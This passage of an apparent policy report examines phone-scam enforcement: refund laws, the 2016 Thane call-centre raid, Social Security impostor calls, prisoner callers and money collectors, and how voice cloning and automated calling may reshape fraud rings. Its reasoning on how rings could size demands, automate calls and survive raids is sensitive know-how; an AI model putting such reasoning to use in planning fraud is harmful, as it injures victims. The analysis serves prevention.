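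Without refund laws, operators have little financial reason to be strict, since they earn fees on fraudulent payments while the customer bears the loss. Operators in Illinois have refunded $750,206 since the state's refund law was signed in August 2025, according to a press release reprinted in Miller's *Question of the day* (2026). The average refund was $1,656, far below the FTC's $10,000 national median for machine losses, perhaps partly because full refunds are mandatory only for new customers. As with bank refunds, these refunds reduce fraudulent callers' income only if they lead operators to stop more payments.

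### Collecting when the voice is cloned

A cloned voice doesn't get around any of these controls, but how much they help depends on the size of the demand. Suppose a ring normally collects $10,000 per victim through machines. With a daily limit of $1,000 per operator, a victim who visits three operators can send only $3,000 that day. Even if a clone doubled the share of people who pay, the ring would take in 40% less than before. But a kidnapper who wants $2,000 would lose nothing, because the victim could visit two operators.

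Couriers can collect much larger sums, but the ring has to pay them, get them to the right address and replace those who are arrested. If each collection costs $1,500, a ransom of $1,100 isn't worth collecting, however many parents believe the cloned voice. Cloning would therefore be most useful to courier rings that already ask for $9,000 or more, as in the family-emergency scam.

Automating calls gives fraud rings more reason to avoid cash pickups, because software can hold hundreds of conversations at once but people still have to collect the cash. A ring that automates its calls will probably prefer gift cards, cryptocurrency machines and online transfers, since victims send those payments themselves. If states close the machines without watching the other channels, callers may switch to gift cards, and store cashiers may be the first to notice.

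## Police action against call centres and callers in prison

Payment controls reduce what a successful call earns, but police can stop the calls altogether by arresting the callers. The best-documented attempt is the campaign against callers who posed as the IRS, which included a very large raid in India. Reports of the calls fell by more than 90% afterwards. But TIGTA, the IRS's watchdog, was also warning the public and shutting down phone numbers at the time, and the scam later recovered in new forms.

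### The raid near Mumbai

The calls began in 2013 and came from at least half a dozen call centres in Thane district, outside Mumbai, according to Udayavani's *Fake call centre scam mastermind arrested in Mumbai*. Indian police raided the centres on the night of 4 October 2016. The centres reportedly employed over 700 people. Police arrested 70 of them and detained hundreds more for questioning. They later shut five call centres in Ahmedabad.

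On 27 October, the US Justice Department unsealed charges against 56 people and five Ahmedabad call centres. Prosecutors said that operators managed the centres in India, callers posed as officials, "runners" in the United States collected the cash, and "domestic managers" told the runners where to go. Six months later, Indian police arrested Sagar Thakkar, the 24-year-old they suspected of running the scheme, at Mumbai airport when he flew in from Dubai, according to The Express Tribune's *Indian police arrest alleged kingpin of US tax scam* (2017).

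Complaints fell quickly after the raid. Indiana's attorney general received nearly 500 about the tax scam in September and 67 in October, according to the City-County Observer's *Telemarketing Complaints plummet following IRS imposter scam raid* (2016). At September's rate, about 65 complaints would have come in the first four days of October, before the raid, so complaints may have almost stopped after it. Nationally, TIGTA recorded more than 500 victims a week at the peak and 30 or fewer a week by March 2017.

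### Separating the raid from the warnings

TIGTA and its partners were also taking many other measures against the scam. Callers demanded iTunes cards in 70 to 80% of cases, so Apple paid for a recorded warning that more than 46 million shoppers heard. Walmart agreed to train its staff and print warnings on cash envelopes. TIGTA called suspicious numbers to confirm that a scammer answered, and persuaded phone companies to shut down 1,102 of the 1,180 numbers it identified. It also used an autodialler to call the scammers more than 143,000 times with an order to stop, which kept their lines busy.

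Canada is a useful comparison because the Thane centres also called Canadians, posing as the Canada Revenue Agency, while Apple's recordings and TIGTA's number shutdowns were aimed at the American calls. Yet Canadian reports also fell to "a small fraction" of their earlier level, the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP) wrote in *Impact of arrests in India, in relation to the CRA scam* (2016). The Better Business Bureau of Mainland BC's *Crackdown in Mumbai has big impact on CRA tax scam* reports 358 complaints for 3 to 9 October and 25 for the following week.

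The first of those weeks includes the raid, so complaints evidently stayed high for a few days afterwards. People may have reported calls late, or other centres may have kept calling until they heard about the raid. Canadian authorities' own warnings are unlikely to have cut complaints by 93% in one week, because they had been running since 2015, over a year before the fall.

TIGTA's totals are also evidence that the raid reduced the number of victims. Warnings mainly persuade more people to hang up, so they should reduce the share of people who pay. By late October 2016, 1.8 million people had reported a call and 9,600 had reported paying, or about 0.5%. Between then and March 2020, another 700,000 people reported a call and 6,200 reported paying, or about 0.9%. The fall in victims therefore came from fewer calls. This doesn't prove that the warnings failed, because people who recognised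 the scam may have stopped reporting it.

The inspector general, J. Russell George, told the Senate in July 2017 that prosecutions had reduced the calls, but that 5,000 to 10,000 people a week were still getting them. He credited public outreach with the fact that most people now hung up, although most had always done so. He also warned that it was "not entirely possible to 'arrest' our way out of this problem", because some of the groups were abroad. TIGTA called education "nearly as important" as catching the criminals.

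### How much of the fraud came back

The drop from 500 victims a week to 30 makes the raid's lasting effect look larger than it was, because the peak was exceptional. TIGTA published running totals, and subtracting each total from the next gives the new victims in each period. The first row uses TIGTA's *Inspector General Comments on Indictment of Alleged IRS Phone Fraud Scammers* (2016) and the last uses TIGTA (2020). The figures are rounded.

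| Period | New reported victims | Victims per week | Reported loss ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2013 to 27 October 2016 | 9,600 | 60 | 50 |
| 28 October 2016 to 31 March 2017 | 700 | 32 | 5 |
| April to September 2017 | 1,700 | 66 | 6 |
| October 2017 to 5 March 2020 | 3,800 | 30 | 19 |

Over the three years before the indictment, an average of 60 victims a week came forward. After it, the rate fell by about half for five months, then returned to about the old average in the spring and summer of 2017. Some who reported then may have paid earlier. The totals rose from 12,027 victims and $60.7 million in September 2017 to more than 15,800 victims and $80 million by March 2020.

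Reports to a Senate fraud hotline followed a similar pattern. Reports of the tax scam fell 94% in the three months after the arrests, according to the Senate Special Committee on Aging (2018). But the hotline received 387 such calls in 2015, 1,680 in 2016 and 381 in 2017, according to McKnight's Senior Living (2019). Calls in the year after the raid were therefore about as frequent as in the year before the surge.

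The estimated savings depend on how many people would otherwise have paid. If 60 people a week had kept paying about $5,050 each, the drop over the first five months prevented about $3 million in reported losses. If the peak of 500 a week had continued, it prevented about $52 million. The larger figure is hard to believe, because victims would have had to lose as much in five months as they had reported losing in the previous three years.

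In Canada, losses eventually rose well above their level before the raid. Victims had reported losing C$5.7 million to fake officials between January 2014 and October 2016. In 2018 alone, victims lost C$6.4 million to the tax scam, according to Public Safety Canada's *Project OCTAVIA (CRA Scam)* (2020). An RCMP officer said that the problem had escalated since 2016 and that smaller shops of "maybe a dozen or 15 people" had replaced the big centres, CTV News reported.

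Canadian losses then dropped to C$1.4 million in 2019, after a joint operation closed 39 call centres in and around Delhi. The RCMP was also running an awareness campaign, so the effects of the closures and the campaign can't be separated using the annual figures. Losses stayed low in 2020, at about C$1.7 million, judging by a later RCMP total. But the RCMP also said that the callers kept changing their story, so some of the fraud may no longer have been counted as tax scams.

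### Whether Social Security calls replaced the tax scam

In the most obvious new story, callers pretended to be from the Social Security Administration, which pays American pensions. They typically threatened arrest, saying that criminals had used the victim's Social Security number. The *Congressional Status Update* (2021) from the agency's inspector general reports that complaints rose in autumn 2018, two years after the Thane raid. The FTC received about 3,200 reports of this scam in 2017 and over 35,000 in 2018.

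Callers can change the agency named in a script overnight, so if the fake tax agents had simply done that, the new calls should have surged in early 2017. Total reports about government impostors are a better test because they include both scripts. That total set a record in September 2016 and didn't exceed it until March 2019, when people filed about 41,400 reports, according to the FTC. The raid therefore seems to have been followed by a real reduction that lasted about two and a half years, rather than immediate displacement. By March 2019, the fraud had recovered under another agency's name.

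It is harder to tell whether the same people were responsible. In one later case, callers believed to be in India posed as both tax and Social Security officials, so at least some rings used both scripts, but this doesn't show that anyone who had worked in Thane made the new calls.

Complaints about the Social Security impostor scam, which replaced the tax scam, rose from about 478,000 in the 2019 fiscal year to over 718,000 in 2020, according to AARP, though part of the increase may come from an online reporting form introduced in November 2019. Victims lost almost $64 million to the Social Security scam in 2021, according to NBC New York (2022), while victims of the tax scam had reported losing $80 million in more than six years.

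Social Security scam calls then fell sharply too. The inspector general received about 105,000 reports in September 2020, 16,000 in September 2021 and 5,430 that November, a drop of 95% in 14 months (SSA OIG, *Quarterly Scam Update*, 2021). The inspector general's updates from that year mention no raid on the scale of the one in Thane. They describe convictions of people who collected the money, a settlement with a Florida phone company that had carried hundreds of thousands of scam calls in one day, and warnings printed on 328 million envelopes.

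American phone companies also had to begin signing calls by 30 June 2021, but complaints that month were already less than half of March's. The cause of this second collapse is unclear, which is a reason to be careful about explaining the first. A script may become less effective as people come to recognise it, whatever the police do. Reports were still far below their 2021 level in mid-2026, according to the SSA OIG's *Quarterly Scam Update* (2026), though Social Security remained the federal agency that impostors most often claimed to represent.

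### Callers who are already in prison

Raids deter callers who have something to lose, but many virtual kidnappers are already serving long sentences. "We're going to put these people in jail?" the FBI's Erik Arbuthnot asked Kushner. "They're already in jail." Ismael Brito Ramirez, who helped bring the fraud to English-speaking families, was in a Mexico City prison for murder and kidnapping when US prosecutors brought new charges that carry up to 20 years.

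Accomplices outside prison are easier to deter than the callers inside. A US court sentenced Ramirez's girlfriend, who had collected a ransom near Houston, to more than seven years in prison. But most victims wired their ransoms to Mexico, where other people collected them. Despite the charges, the fraud spread to more prisons in Mexico and to prisons in Puerto Rico and the Dominican Republic.

Taking away prisoners' phones would work against callers with or without cloned voices, but it has been difficult in practice. Officials in the Mexican state of Tamaulipas installed equipment to block prisoners' calls, but it was so powerful that it cut off mobile service across the surrounding city. A more precise method is to run a small mobile network inside the prison that connects only approved phones. Searches can also help, but prisoners who smuggled in one phone can often smuggle in another.

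Mexican prisons also have less incentive to pay for the equipment because many of the families it would protect are in the United States. American authorities could reasonably offer to pay for it, starting with the prisons that traced calls come from. If they equipped some prisons before others, they could compare the number of calls traced to each group to find out whether the equipment worked.

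A prisoner needs about a hundred calls for each payment, so if guards halved his time on the phone, he would lose about half his income.

### Catching the collectors

Outside prisons, police mostly catch the people who handle the money. Japanese police caught only 69 main organisers of special fraud in 2025, about one for every 400 reported cases. An organiser may run a ring responsible for hundreds of frauds, so catching those 69 could matter despite their small number.

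The police dealt with 6,575 cases in 2025, one fewer than the year before, while reported cases rose by almost a third, so the share they dealt with fell from about 31% to 24%. Arresting people who collect money at the door also does little to prevent most of the losses, because victims now mostly pay online.

American cases show that a ring can replace its collectors cheaply. Nancy Frye, who pleaded guilty in Connecticut, earned about $40 for each wire transfer she picked up. She and the people she recruited received $583,391 from as many as 527 victims. That is about $1,100 per victim, and her fee was less than 4% of that amount. In Florida, police found Abhijeetsinh Jadeja with more than 90 prepaid cards in February 2014, and he admitted taking part in the fraud. He kept collecting money for almost three more years before TIGTA and other agents arrested him.

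Even stopping a large group of collectors may not stop the calls. In May 2016, agents arrested two members of the ten-person ring that had more than 7,000 victims. The ring's activity ended around then, according to prosecutors, but the scam peaked that autumn. By then most of the fake tax agents were asking for iTunes cards. Victims could pay with these over the phone, so the callers no longer needed anyone to pick up a wire transfer.

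Arresting collectors can be more useful if it leads to a manager. In May 2017, a business owner in Louisiana told TIGTA that he had posted a $25,000 cheque to a fake tax lawyer in Houston. Agents watched the delivery and noticed Vedas Engineer in a car nearby. They arrested him days later as he tried to fly to India. He turned out to be directing many of the collectors, and he pleaded guilty to a conspiracy that had taken in more than $1.7 million.

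Prosecutions have become more common. By January 2020, US authorities had charged 170 people over the tax scam, and courts had sentenced 93 of them to a combined 393 years, an average of a little over four years each. One was the operator of an Indian call centre, who admitted causing losses of $25 million to $65 million. He was unusual in facing an American court, because the callers could normally stay in India.

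Family-emergency rings have been easier for police to reach because some of their callers, who have to sound like American grandsons, work closer to their victims. US prosecutors charged 25 people over the calls from Montreal and 16 over those from the Dominican Republic. These figures don't show how many were convicted, and nobody seems to have measured whether losses to family-emergency scams fell after either case.

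### When software makes the calls

The Thane raid worked for a while because the fraud needed hundreds of people. A centre with 700 staff is hard to hide, and police can remove its trained callers, managers and equipment in one night. The Canadian experience suggests that rings have already responded by splitting into smaller groups. Software that can hold the conversation would let a dozen people in a flat make as many calls as the old centre did, and they would be harder to find.

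Research on automated scam calls supports part of this prediction. In Heiding and colleagues' survey, AI voices performed about as well as human scammers. But no published study seems to have tested whether software can keep a frightened parent on the line for hours, answer unexpected questions and collect a payment. Because most calls fail early, a ring could still save most of the labour by using software for the first few minutes and passing anyone who believed it to a human.

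Raids would be less useful against rings that automate their calls. Heiding and colleagues' estimates suggest that an automated system takes many months to repay the cost of building it, so destroying the only copy would hurt a ring badly. But a ring with a backup could start again as soon as it had new phone numbers, perhaps within a few days. After the Thane raids, rings had to find and train new callers, which may be why the fraud took two years to recover.

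Automation would also remove prisoners' advantage of having time to make so many failed calls. If software can make the calls, someone outside prison can run the same fraud with better equipment. Unlike Ramirez, that person could still be deterred by the threat of prison, if they live somewhere the police will act.

Voice cloning adds to these changes mainly in family-emergency scams. If software supplies the grandson's voice and accent, the ring no longer has to recruit callers in Montreal. It can operate from a country that doesn't cooperate with American police, and only the courier has to be near the victim.

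Collectors would still risk arrest if software replaced callers, because they have to pick up the money in person with false driving licences. Harshkumar Patel, who pleaded guilty in Wisconsin, used at least 12 identities to collect more than 600 transfers in about seven months, or roughly 20 a week. At that pace, a ring with 500 paying victims a week would need about 25 collectors if each victim sent one transfer. Replacing 700 callers with software wouldn't reduce that number. Arresting one collector would cut the ring's capacity to collect by about 4%, while arresting one of 700 callers would cut its capacity to call by about 0.1%.

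This makes collectors a better target than callers, but only where police can arrest them faster than the ring can hire replacements at $40 a pickup. When victims pay with gift cards or online transfers, someone still has to cash the codes or open the receiving accounts, so police would need to trace these people through card companies' and banks' records as well as through deliveries. Those records are the same whether a person or a program made the call.
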